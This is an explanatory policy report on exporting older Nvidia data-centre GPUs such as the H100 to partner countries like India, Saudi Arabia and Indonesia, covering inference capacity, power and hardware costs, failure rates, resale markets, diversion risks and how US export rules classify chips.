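# Exporting older data-centre GPUs to partner countries: uses, export controls and safeguards

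## What exporting older AI chips to partner countries would mean

A data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip built to do the large amount of arithmetic that AI models require. The companies that train the largest models keep buying newer GPUs, but the ones they replace can still be used for years to answer users' questions. Some of these older chips could go to partner countries, meaning countries that the United States treats as friendly enough to consider for chip exports, whether or not they are treaty allies. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips at issue, and US export rules govern where they may go. Exporting older chips is difficult mainly because, although slower than new ones, they are still fast enough for a rival to want.

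### What the chips do

GPUs were first made to draw video-game graphics, which requires doing the same simple calculation on many pieces of data at once. AI models require the same kind of computation. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chips as "optimized for parallel computation" and suited to both training and running models.

Training creates a model. Thousands of GPUs process enormous amounts of text, compare the model's predictions with the actual text, and adjust the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to reduce the error. Inference uses the finished model to answer users. The weights stay fixed, and the model produces its answer one fragment of a word at a time. The GPU must read the weights from its memory again for each fragment.

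So the two jobs strain different parts of the chip. Training usually runs up against the speed of calculation, and inference against memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis from a Washington think tank. A rough calculation shows why. A model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes. A chip that reads 4.8 terabytes a second needs about 15 milliseconds to go through them once, so a lone user gets at most about 70 fragments a second, however fast the arithmetic. (Operators soften the limit by answering many users with each pass through memory.)

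Comparing two Nvidia chips comes close to a controlled test of whether memory limits inference speed. The H100 and the H200 use the same processor, but the H200 has more memory and reads it faster. NVIDIA (2023) put the H200's inference speed on a 70-billion-weight model at nearly double the H100's. That is the manufacturer's figure for one model, but it is what we would expect if memory were the limit.

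A chip can therefore fall behind for frontier training (training the most capable models of the day) and still serve users well. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress estimated that the H200 gave about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300, Nvidia's flagship at the time, but only 70% as much training arithmetic per dollar. Newer chips still had up to a fivefold advantage on the inference jobs that suited them best. The institute says its conclusions largely apply to the H100 too, though they probably apply less well to inference because the H100 has weaker memory.

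Using more chips can also make up for the lower performance of older ones. According to a note from the research firm Alpine Macro, reported in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), Google still runs its own seven- and eight-year-old AI chips at full utilisation, and better software has raised the performance of Nvidia's five-year-old A100 to two to three times its original level. But more chips use more electricity, and at some point the power bill makes older chips uneconomic.

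### Which chips count as mid-life

The A100 was already shipping when NVIDIA (2020) announced full production in May 2020. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that the H100 reached full production in September 2022, with the first systems due in October. Large cloud companies were only beginning to offer it in March 2023, when NVIDIA (2023) described Oracle's supply as limited. The H200 was due in the second quarter of 2024, and together with the H100 it makes up the Hopper generation.

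The H100 is now two generations behind NVIDIA's newest data-centre chips. NVIDIA (2024) unveiled Blackwell, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation, in March 2024. According to the research group Epoch AI, Blackwell first sold in late 2024 and made up the majority of sales by mid-2025. Hopper chips continued to sell through late 2025. Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, was ramping into full production by 31 May 2026, according to NVIDIA (2026), and The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* reported that systems were on their way to customers.

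A mid-life GPU here means a data-centre GPU that is about two to five years into service and that at least one newer generation has overtaken. The term has no standing in US law, which classifies chips by performance rather than age. In late 2026 the H100 is the central case, though not every H100 qualifies. One from the first deliveries is about four years old, while one installed at the end of 2025 is still too young. The first A100s are more than six years old, which puts them past the range. In October 2026 the State of AI Report's *Compute Index* classed the A100's generation as legacy, with several fleets being phased out. The earliest Blackwells are just reaching two years. Stronger chips enter the category every year, so the US government will soon have to decide on Blackwells too, whatever it decides about H100s.

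Mid-life GPUs such as the H100 are still in use. The Institute for Progress estimates that recent generations have been used for frontier training for roughly four years, which would end the H100's turn at about now. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper GPUs, the H100's generation. Colossus, the fleet of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 150,000 H100s in June 2025, and the Compute Index records that the AI developer Anthropic began leasing Colossus 1 in May 2026. H100 rental prices rose by around 20% over the first part of 2026, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA confirms Vera Rubin launch for Q3 as Blackwell demand keeps climbing*. An American owner who sells H100s abroad therefore gives up hardware that still earns money at home, and the buyer gets hardware that can still train models as well as run them.

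### Exports, re-exports and licences

Most movements of a chip are exports, re-exports or in-country transfers, and US rules can require permission for all three. An export sends the chip out of the United States, such as when an American company ships GPUs to a buyer in Mumbai. A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, such as when the Indian buyer sells the GPUs to a firm in Dubai. An in-country transfer changes the chip's user or its use within a single foreign country, such as when the buyer sells the GPUs to another firm in Mumbai.

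Exporting a chip may require a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. Whether the exporter needs one depends on the chip, the destination, the recipient and the use. Each licence covers a particular transaction, and the exporter must describe the goods, the buyer, the final user and the purpose. BIS usually consults other departments before it approves the application, refuses it, or approves it with conditions. Officials must presume refusal for some transactions and judge others case by case.

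US export controls continue to apply after a chip is first sold. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025), a law firm's guide for operators, describes controls on the physical export of GPUs and on their later re-export to third countries. Without re-export controls, a buyer in a permitted country could resell the chips to a forbidden one. The controls apply to the chip itself, not just to the American seller. They also cover many chips made abroad with US technology, which matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's processors.

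Export controls are hard to apply to rented chips because the customer uses them over a network and nothing crosses a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, addresses this gap. Among other things, it places duties on overseas data centres that start serving Chinese companies after the chips have arrived.

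### Three aims that collide

US policy is to spread AI built on American technology. *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, supports this aim. It argues that American infrastructure abroad would bring development benefits to the host countries, and export revenue and influence over technical standards to the United States. It warns that many countries may otherwise settle for cheaper Chinese systems that are good enough. The paper does not discuss used chips, but it notes that some deployments of trained models do not need top-tier chips, which is directly relevant to older hardware.

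Washington also wants to keep advanced computing power from China. The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from 2026 production as China. With unrestricted H200 sales to China, the estimate falls to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because they depend on Chinese demand and on how developers use the newest chips. These estimates concern large direct sales to China, whereas a shipment to a partner country affects this aim only through remote access or diversion, the movement of chips to a place or owner that the export rules forbid.

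Another concern is compute security, which means protecting chips, and the models that run on them, from diversion, forbidden use and theft. It overlaps with the China question but is distinct from it. A criminal group that steals a model's weights from a badly guarded data centre does harm even if no chips are diverted.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November 2026 rule, commits the government in a single sentence to promoting global adoption of American technology and preventing its use against US security. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, acknowledges the tension between these aims more openly. It describes a formula with competing variables, setting diversion through third countries against a demand for computing too large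 for the United States to meet on its own soil.

Malaysia shows how serving one aim can damage another. Sending American chips to data centres there served the aim of spreading US technology. But AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) reports that the Chinese developers ByteDance and Alibaba were then using large volumes of US chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, which they could do without smuggling. The article is a commentary against large-scale chip exports and concerns chips in general, but its explanation seems right and applies to old chips as much as to new ones: a country that imports GPUs without a plan for using them at home will tend to rent them out, and the largest customers outside America are likely to be Chinese.

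Tightening the rules can also backfire. Days after the November 2026 rule took effect, a seller called GPU Mart credited it with a surge in sales of Nvidia's B300, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). A vendor in Shenzhen said that he also sold to Russians and Iranians. Operators who can no longer rent to Chinese customers may be selling the hardware instead, in which case a rule against remote access would increase diversion. So far the only evidence comes from dealers with stock to sell, so this effect is possible but not established.

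Older GPUs are useful to Chinese buyers for the same reasons they are useful to partner countries. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* reports that Chinese firms have been rebuilding second-hand A100s and H100s into inference systems. In June 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that prices in China for servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled, to as much as $82,000.

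### Where the idea comes from

No government programme or published proposal appears to deal specifically with exporting used or mid-life GPUs to partner countries. The idea has to be pieced together from two mostly separate debates, about selling chips abroad and about what happens to old ones.

In July 2026 the trading firm Compute Exchange opened a resale market for used data-centre GPUs, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). The closest thing to a policy proposal is Fierce Network's opinion piece *My cunning plan to solve America's AI computing shortage*, which calls for large cloud companies to report and certify the accelerators they retire, tax incentives for reuse, and a clearinghouse to match chips with buyers. But the proposal would direct the chips to American industry. Official policy on older chips has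 mostly concerned China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set case-by-case review for sales to China of chips at about the level of the H200 and below.

Much of the evidence on exports to partner countries comes from arguments about new chips. What analysts have learned about diversion should mostly apply to older chips too, because a working H100 can do the same calculations after three years in a rack as it could when new. Estimates of a new chip's price and remaining life will not apply to a used one.

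The most direct argument that retired chips would suit a particular country is about India. Arssh Kumar, a computer-science student writing in the newspaper *Rising Kashmir* before August 2026, describes GPUs moving from frontier training to everyday inference. India has hundreds of millions of users, with demand concentrated near its cities, and Kumar calls it "arguably the ideal place for that second life". As evidence that older chips hold their value, he points to CoreWeave, a US cloud operator that leased out returned Hopper GPUs at close to their original rates.

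Kumar presents this as the best counter-argument to his own worry that India has tied public money to hardware that loses value quickly. He is not proposing an export scheme. He also says the cascade works only if there is real demand at the bottom of it, which is hard to judge in India. The government's IndiaAI Mission lets start-ups and researchers rent a GPU for about 65 rupees an hour, well below cost, so heavy use may reflect only the subsidy.

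A later report makes the condition look more pressing. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported in October that companies supplying GPUs to the IndiaAI Mission were likely to sell capacity to foreign firms as well. Foreign customers may pay better, or Indian demand at full price may be weaker than the subsidised figures suggest. If Indian demand is weaker, India has a milder form of the problem Malaysia had. Weak demand then becomes a security concern, because suppliers with idle chips need other customers and someone has to check who those customers are.

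### A shipment of 10,000 H100s

Suppose a US cloud company sells 10,000 used H100s, a realistic number, to an operator in India, Saudi Arabia or Indonesia. At the usual eight GPUs per server, the shipment would be 1,250 machines. Colossus held 15 times as many H100s in mid-2025, so the purchase would not put the buyer among the leading AI developers. It would still be large for a national programme. By Kumar's count, India's public pool has a little over 58,000 GPUs of all kinds, and adding these would increase it by about a sixth.

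The obstacles differ by country. India has the users, but there is doubt about how many would pay. Saudi Arabia has the money, and CSET suggests that US partnerships with it and the United Arab Emirates could serve as prototypes for later deals. But a Saudi operator can probably afford new chips, so it may not want old ones. Lu and Winter-Levy include Indonesia among the few emerging markets where they would concentrate American support, but they also note that Huawei helped build its telecoms networks. BIS now lists Indonesia among five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

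An official with this application on the desk would have to answer these questions:

- How many people could 10,000 H100s serve in that country, and would the electricity and upkeep cost more than the service is worth?
- Do US controls cover the H100, and would they cover a slower chip offered in its place?
- Which licence, if any, does the destination require, and does the answer change with the nationality of the operator's owners?
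- How likely is it that the chips, or their computing power, will end up with Chinese companies?
- Who may use the chips, and how must the operator protect the building, the network and the models?
- How could anyone confirm, a year or three years later, that all 10,000 are still where the seller sent them?
- Would the partner, or the United States, do better with something else, such as new chips or rented time on GPUs that stay in America?

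## How many people an older GPU cluster can serve, and at what cost

Going by published benchmarks, 10,000 H100s running a small open model could answer ten long requests a day from each of about 24 million people. With a larger open model, they could do the same for about 5 million. Electricity would cost roughly $14 million a year. The chips would cost around $200 million, which is harder to justify because used H100s in 2026 are expensive for the work they do.

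### Speed, memory and power

The table compares the A100 and the H100 with the B200, a Blackwell chip. The arithmetic and memory figures for the H100 and B200 come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, from a research firm that benchmarks AI chips. The rest are Nvidia's own ratings. All the speeds are "dense" ones. Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high, which a chip reaches only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero. (Total processing performance, the speed measure in US chip rules, uses dense speeds too.)

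| | A100 (80 GB) | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations a second | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| 8-bit floating-point arithmetic | none | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| 4-bit floating-point arithmetic | none | none | 9,000 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 80 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Maximum chip power, watts | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers chips released from the mid-2000s through 2025. It found that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Release prices doubled about every five years and power draw about every 15. From A100 to H100, arithmetic speed tripled while memory size did not change. From H100 to B200, however, arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth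 all grew about 2.3-fold.

Memory bandwidth limits inference mainly while the model generates its answer. When the GPU processes the user's prompt, it handles many tokens (words or fragments of words) in a single pass. It therefore does a lot of arithmetic for each weight it reads from memory, and arithmetic speed is the limit. When the model generates its answer, each weight needs only two operations per user in each pass, a multiplication and an addition. With weights stored at one byte each, an H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one weight, so it would need to serve nearly 300 users at once before arithmetic speed became the limit. Operators often cannot fit that many, because each user's conversation also takes up memory.

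In Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025), one H200 running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, generated 188 tokens a second for a single user. When 128 users shared the chip, it generated 3,968 a second in total, about 21 times as many, but only 31 for each user.

The benefit of extra memory depends on the model. The H200 has 76% more memory than the H100 and 43% more bandwidth. *Blackwell Dominates*, by the GPU rental firm CloudRift, found that the H200 had 1.83 to 2.14 times the H100's throughput on three models with long inputs. The extra bandwidth alone would not explain that gain, so the extra memory probably helped too, though CloudRift thought its H100 results looked low. The difference was only about 9% on gpt-oss-120b, where SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B B200 vs H200* reports 6,958 tokens a second for the H200 and its *gpt-oss 120B — B200 vs H100* reports 6,362 for the H100,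 at about the same speed per user.

The B200 reached 36,090 tokens a second in the same test, 5.7 times the H100's figure, compared with a 2.3-fold gap in the table. Much of the difference probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 can't do. It can store weights in four bits, but it has to expand them before calculating, so this saves memory without speeding up the arithmetic.

### Which models fit on one server

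An eight-GPU H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory. A model needs about one gigabyte per billion weights at eight bits per weight, and half that at four bits. The server also needs memory for users' conversations, so a model that barely fits will serve few people. The sizes below are based on weight counts from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, except for MiniMax M2.5, whose count comes from the cloud company Lambda.

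| Open-weight model | Weights, billions | Gigabytes at 8 bits | Gigabytes at 4 bits | Fits on one H100 server? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 120 | 120 | 60 | Yes |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 229 | 229 | 115 | Yes |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 | 428 | 214 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 | 552 | 276 | Tightly at 8 bits |
| GLM 5.3 | 744 | 744 | 372 | Only at 4 bits |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | Only at 4 bits |
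| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 1,600 | 800 | No |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 2,800 | 1,400 | No |

Many of these models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. MiniMax M2.5 uses about 10 billion of its 229 billion, according to Lambda. That makes it faster than its size suggests, but all 229 billion still have to fit in memory.

An operator can spread a larger model over several servers, but data moves much more slowly between servers than within one. Each chip in an H100 server exchanges data with the others at 450 gigabytes a second, while the network between servers carries about 50 gigabytes a second per chip. SemiAnalysis reports that the H100's generation "struggles to serve K3 at all". The shipment could therefore run a good range of open models, including some with several hundred billion weights, but not the largest ones.

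### How many users 10,000 H100s can serve

The capacity sum is:

users served = (tokens per second per GPU × GPUs × utilisation × 86,400) ÷ tokens per user per day

There are 86,400 seconds in a day. Utilisation is the share of the fleet's full capacity that people actually use, averaged over the day.

The estimate for a small model uses the throughput SemiAnalysis measured on gpt-oss-120b, which was 6,362 tokens a second, counting both input and output. Each user received 90 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, roughly a long document and a reply of a page or two. The estimate assumes that each user makes ten such requests a day, or 90,000 tokens, and it is very sensitive to that assumption.

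For a larger model, SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* gives a cost of $0.26 per million tokens on an H100 that costs $1.17 an hour to own and run. That implies 4.5 million tokens an hour, or 1,250 a second.

If demand were constant, the fleet could run at full capacity all day and serve 61 million people with the small model or 12 million with the larger one. Demand varies because people in one country tend to be awake at the same time. If the busiest hour brings 2.5 times the average load, the operator needs enough chips for that hour, so average utilisation cannot go above 40% without making people wait.

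- Small model: 6,362 × 10,000 × 0.4 × 86,400 ÷ 90,000 = 24.4 million users.
- Larger model: 1,250 × 10,000 × 0.4 × 86,400 ÷ 90,000 = 4.8 million users.

The operator could sell idle night hours for work that can wait, such as translating archives. This would bring in money but would not raise the number of people the fleet can serve at its peak.

The same GPUs can serve more people if users accept slower responses. Lambda ran MiniMax M2.5 on four H100s and got 7,644 tokens a second, or 1,911 per GPU, but answers took about 13 seconds to begin. At that rate, the larger model's figure would rise to 7.3 million users.

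Coding agents, which work through long tasks and reread their own history at every step, change the estimate much more. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of such work on an H100 at $0.08 per million tokens, which implies about 4,000 tokens a second. The cost is that low because the server caches most of the history instead of recomputing it. If we also assume that each developer's agents use 10 million tokens a day, the shipment would support about 140,000 developers. The same chips would therefore provide very different amounts of service to a government that wants chatbots for schools and one that wants coding agents for its software industry.

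A100s would generate far fewer tokens. *NVIDIA A100 80GB PCIe (2x)* (2025) reports that two A100s running gpt-oss-120b peaked at 1,674 output tokens a second, or 837 each. Signal65's single H200 generated more than four times as many, but this ratio is rough because the tests used different prompts and software.

### What electricity costs, and when old chips stop paying

Nvidia rates its own eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts. At about 10 kilowatts each, 1,250 servers draw 12.5 megawatts. Adding 30% for cooling and electrical losses brings the site total to about 16 megawatts. SemiAnalysis' benchmark figures imply a lower total of 13.7 megawatts, or 1.37 kilowatts per H100 including overheads.

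Running the cluster at 16 megawatts all year uses about 142 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $14 million a year, or about 60 cents for each user of the small model and $3 for each user of the larger one.

New chips use much less electricity for the same work. On gpt-oss-120b, the H100 needs about 0.060 kilowatt-hours per million tokens and the B200 about 0.013, a 4.5-fold difference. Mihir Kshirsagar argues in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that a large enough gap makes an old chip uneconomical to run. He cites an index that puts the efficiency advantage of Blackwell, the B200's generation, at roughly 25-fold, much larger than the gap on gpt-oss-120b.

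At current rents, the H100 is far from the point where electricity would use up all its rental income. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported rents of $2.74 an hour in mid-October. At that rent, an H100 drawing 1.37 kilowatts would reach that point only if electricity cost $2 per kilowatt-hour.

But rents depend on how scarce new chips are. Suppose new chips became plentiful, and competition pushed the price of tokens down to what they cost to produce on the newest hardware. If a new chip produces 12 times as many tokens per dollar, an hour's output from an H100 that costs $1.17 an hour would sell for about 10 cents. The H100 uses 1.37 kilowatt-hours in that time, so it would no longer cover even its electricity if power cost more than about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table repeats this calculation for other jobs, using benchmark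 ratios from SemiAnalysis.

| Job | New chip's advantage in tokens per dollar | Power price at which the H100 stops paying, per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5/M2.7, 8-bit on both chips, against B200 | 2.6 times | 33 cents |
| gpt-oss-120b, against B200 | 3.8 times | 22 cents |
| MiniMax M2.5, fast service, 4-bit on B200 | 8.2 times | 10 cents |
| Qwen 3.5 397B, coding agents, 4-bit on B300 | 12 times | 7 cents |

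The 8.2 figure comes from SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H100 FP8 on MiniMax-M2.5*, where the advantage falls to 4.0 times if users accept slower answers. The 12 comes from SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX*, which warns that the newer hardware also used a smaller number format. The firm's other page on the same model gives ratios of about 5.4 to 7, depending on speed, which would put the limit at 12 to 16 cents. So the H100 looks economical for ordinary chat in most places with reasonably cheap power, but may not be for fast service and agents. Vera Rubin will presumably lower all these limits.

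A shortage of power can matter more than its price. The 13.7 megawatts that run 10,000 H100s would run about 8,000 B200s, which would produce 4.5 times as many tokens as the H100s on the small model. A partner with a limited grid connection should save its power for new chips if it can get them. A partner with spare electricity and an ordinary air-cooled building has more use for old chips, especially since Vera Rubin systems require liquid cooling throughout, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*. Power constraints and older buildings keep such chips profitable in America too, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

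The hardware costs much more than the power. Philpot, the marketing director of Luxor Technology, put the price of a used eight-GPU H100 server at $150,000 to $180,000 in early 2026. At that price, the shipment would cost between $188 million and $225 million. Spread over three years, the midpoint of that range is about $69 million a year, nearly five times the electricity bill. Hardware and power together would cost about $3.40 a year per user of the small model and $17 per user of the larger one, excluding staff, buildings, networks and repairs.

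That may well be affordable, but new chips would still be better value for a buyer who could get them. Philpot put a new B300 server at about $500,000, three times the price of the used one. If a B300 does at least as well as a B200, the new server would produce nearly four times as many tokens on the larger model and almost six times as many on the small one. A low hourly price also does not help if the operator leaves chips idle. Downing (2026) reported in *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* that a firm paying $13,200 a month for four H200s could not match the list price of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

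### Failures, warranties and India's A100 dispute

The best-known failure figures for H100s come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of them. In 54 days the company recorded 419 disruptions, 148 of them GPU failures. Philpot converts this into a failure rate of 9% a year, but 148 failures give only about 6%. Faults in the GPUs' memory account for most of the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* attributes half of the disruptions to GPUs and their memory together, which gives nearly 9%.

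For 10,000 GPUs, those rates mean 600 to 900 failures a year, or 12 to 17 a week. If every failure permanently disabled a GPU and nobody replaced any, the higher rate would remove about a quarter of the fleet in three years. Actual losses would probably be smaller, since a restart can clear some faults. Failures also do less harm in inference than in training. A single fault can stop a training run that uses thousands of GPUs, while an inference operator loses one server out of 1,250 and sends that server's users to the others.

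Meta's figures cover less than two months, and the exported chips would already be several years old. Longer records exist for the US supercomputer Titan, which used earlier Nvidia GPUs that drew less power. According to Sean Goedecke, a software blogger, more than 95% of the GPUs in its best-cooled section survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90% for the GPUs nearest the cold air, but only a little over 60% for those at the top of the same section. An operator in Riyadh or Jakarta could lose a lot of hardware by spending too little on cooling.

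Philpot distinguishes used servers, which are sold as is, from refurbished ones, which a reseller has tested and may cover with a warranty. Refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than used ones. Old servers may also need new memory and storage, which became much more expensive in late 2025 and early 2026.

In February 2025, Firstpost's *Indian startups being offered last-gen, end-of-life GPUs in IndiaAI Mission* reported complaints that cloud companies were supplying A100s to the IndiaAI Mission, a public programme, after Nvidia had discontinued them. A100s made up 176 of the 18,693 GPUs, less than 1%. In *Concerns mount over outdated Nvidia A100 GPUs in India’s AI Mission*, Hemant reports that one bidder accused providers of trying to "palm off" obsolete chips. Sunil Gupta, who runs the cloud company Yotta, warned that operators might be unable to get technical support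 or replacements when a chip failed.

Other suppliers defended the A100s. Tarun Dua of E2E Networks said the chips were still powerful and widely available, and that AI work does not always need the latest hardware. Anuj Bairathi of Cyfuture called older GPUs cost-effective. Many of these people were competing for the same contracts, so both sides had a commercial interest in the argument.

The two reports disagree about what "end of life" means. Firstpost says the A100 would get no more software updates, security patches or technical support. Hemant says the manufacturer has stopped making and selling the product and support could be limited or unavailable. Hemant's account fits later events better. In November 2025, A100s were running gpt-oss-120b, a model released well after Nvidia discontinued the chip, and in 2026 CoreWeave signed A100 contracts that run into 2029. Spare parts seem a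 more realistic worry than software, at least for now.

The complaint about money is stronger. Some bidders said the government was subsidising each A100 by 54 rupees and better GPUs by only 28. A subsidy like that encourages users to choose the worse chip. Since 176 old GPUs drew these complaints, a government that takes 10,000 should expect accusations that America is dumping its cast-offs, and should be ready to publish the price, warranty and test results.

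### Is there a surplus to export?

All of this assumes that an American owner has 10,000 H100s to spare. Kshirsagar's essay on whether cloud companies are right to depreciate GPUs over five or six years implies that owners soon will. He quotes Nvidia's defence that old chips are reused for inference and general computing, but doubts that the resale market is big enough. Nvidia's data-centre revenue exceeds $115 billion a year, and the market for older chips is far smaller. Most businesses rent computing rather than buy servers. Anyone who does buy needs power, cooling and expertise, so the potential buyers are largely the same companies that are trying to sell.

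New GPU generations also arrive every 12 to 18 months, which may be too fast for the market to absorb the old ones. As evidence, Kshirsagar notes that the rental price of an H100 had fallen from over $8 an hour to $2.10 by December 2025, a price he takes to be little more than running costs.

A thin resale market would help an export scheme, because partner countries could buy old GPUs cheaply from owners with few other customers. If Nvidia is right that old chips stay in demand in the US, partner countries would have to compete with American customers who rent them.

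H100 rents so far in 2026 have favoured Nvidia. The Korean journalist 정 reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) that they rose 22% in a month to $3.28 an hour in early September, apparently because companies could not get enough newer chips. By mid-October H100s were actually renting for $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. These figures come from different indices and are volatile, but all are above December's $2.10. Rents were rising again in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The claim that rents barely covered running costs also looks doubtful, because SemiAnalysis estimates the full cost of an H100 at $1.17 an hour for a large cloud company.

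Resale prices are less clear, since most public prices are asking prices. *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of the marketplace Stoa, showed an H100 at $25,860 and a B200 at $43,860 in August 2026, though it labels some of its other figures illustrative. At those prices, an H100 costs 59% as much as a B200, which does about four to six times the work. SiliconANGLE reported that buyers' requests to the resale market Compute Exchange ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. Chinese demand also keeps prices up.

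A100s look more like a surplus. In October 2026 a dealer listed 9,600 of them on eBay, with 4,200 server processors and 300 racks, for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. That is about $6,200 per GPU including the other hardware, well below Stoa's $9,490 for the chip alone. The lot is almost exactly the same size as the example shipment and costs less than a third as much, but its chips are much slower and probably more than halfway through their working life.

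Accounting affects which companies will sell their older GPUs. Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over its expected life, and companies disagree about how long that is. In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, while Meta raised its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry thinks companies assume far too long a life and, as Ma reported, estimates that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. A company that bought an H100 for $30,000 four years ago still values it at $10,000 if it depreciates over six years, and at nothing if it depreciates over four. Either company would book a profit by selling at early-2026 resale prices of roughly $20,000.

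Renting out the H100s would usually earn more than selling them, though. At $2.74 an hour, 10,000 H100s rented around the clock would bring in $240 million a year, more than the whole fleet would have fetched at early-2026 resale prices. An owner has a strong reason to sell only if better GPUs can use the same power. At September's rents, the 8,000 B200s that fit the same power supply would earn about 65% more than the H100s, and by late November B200 rents had risen further. But the owner has to be able to buy the B200s, which may be difficult because the H100s are valuable only when GPUs are scarce.

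A real surplus therefore probably depends on new chips becoming easier to get. Philpot expects hardware installed now to reach the resale market between 2028 and 2030. Linda Li of the recycling company Re-Teck argued in a talk that owners should plan a second use before installing the machines (reported in Vincent, 2026, *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*). By 2028 the chips on offer will include many Blackwells, and the last H100s will be nearing the end of their mid-life years. A partner that wants 10,000 H100s today will have to outbid American customers for them.

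## Working out whether a given chip is controlled

US export controls cover the H100s in the example shipment and almost every other mid-life data-centre GPU. The rules classify a chip by its rated speed and its rated speed per square millimetre.

### How the rule measures a chip

Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, an entry in the US control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set the entry's thresholds in a rule that took effect in November 2023. The main measure is total processing performance:

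TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second, in trillions. Data sheets count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. TPP is therefore the speed on the data sheet multiplied by the number of bits in each input. A chip rated at 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one rated at 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip handles several formats, the one with the highest TPP counts.

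The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. (Only logic silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors counts, but all the chips below use it.) The entry has two parts:

- **3A090.a** covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.
- **3A090.b** covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

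Among data-centre chips, only those in the weaker .b category, not those in .a, can qualify for the licence exception that lets an exporter notify BIS instead of applying for a licence.

The original 2022 rule controlled a chip only if its TPP reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, close copies of the A100 and H100 with slower links, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe. The 2023 rule dropped the data-exchange test. It added a density test because buyers could otherwise have combined many small chips, each below the TPP threshold, into an equally powerful system.

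Later rules have mostly added to the entry without changing these numbers. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The presumption covers chips whose designers BIS has not vetted, so it makes no difference to an H100, whose published figures meet the thresholds.

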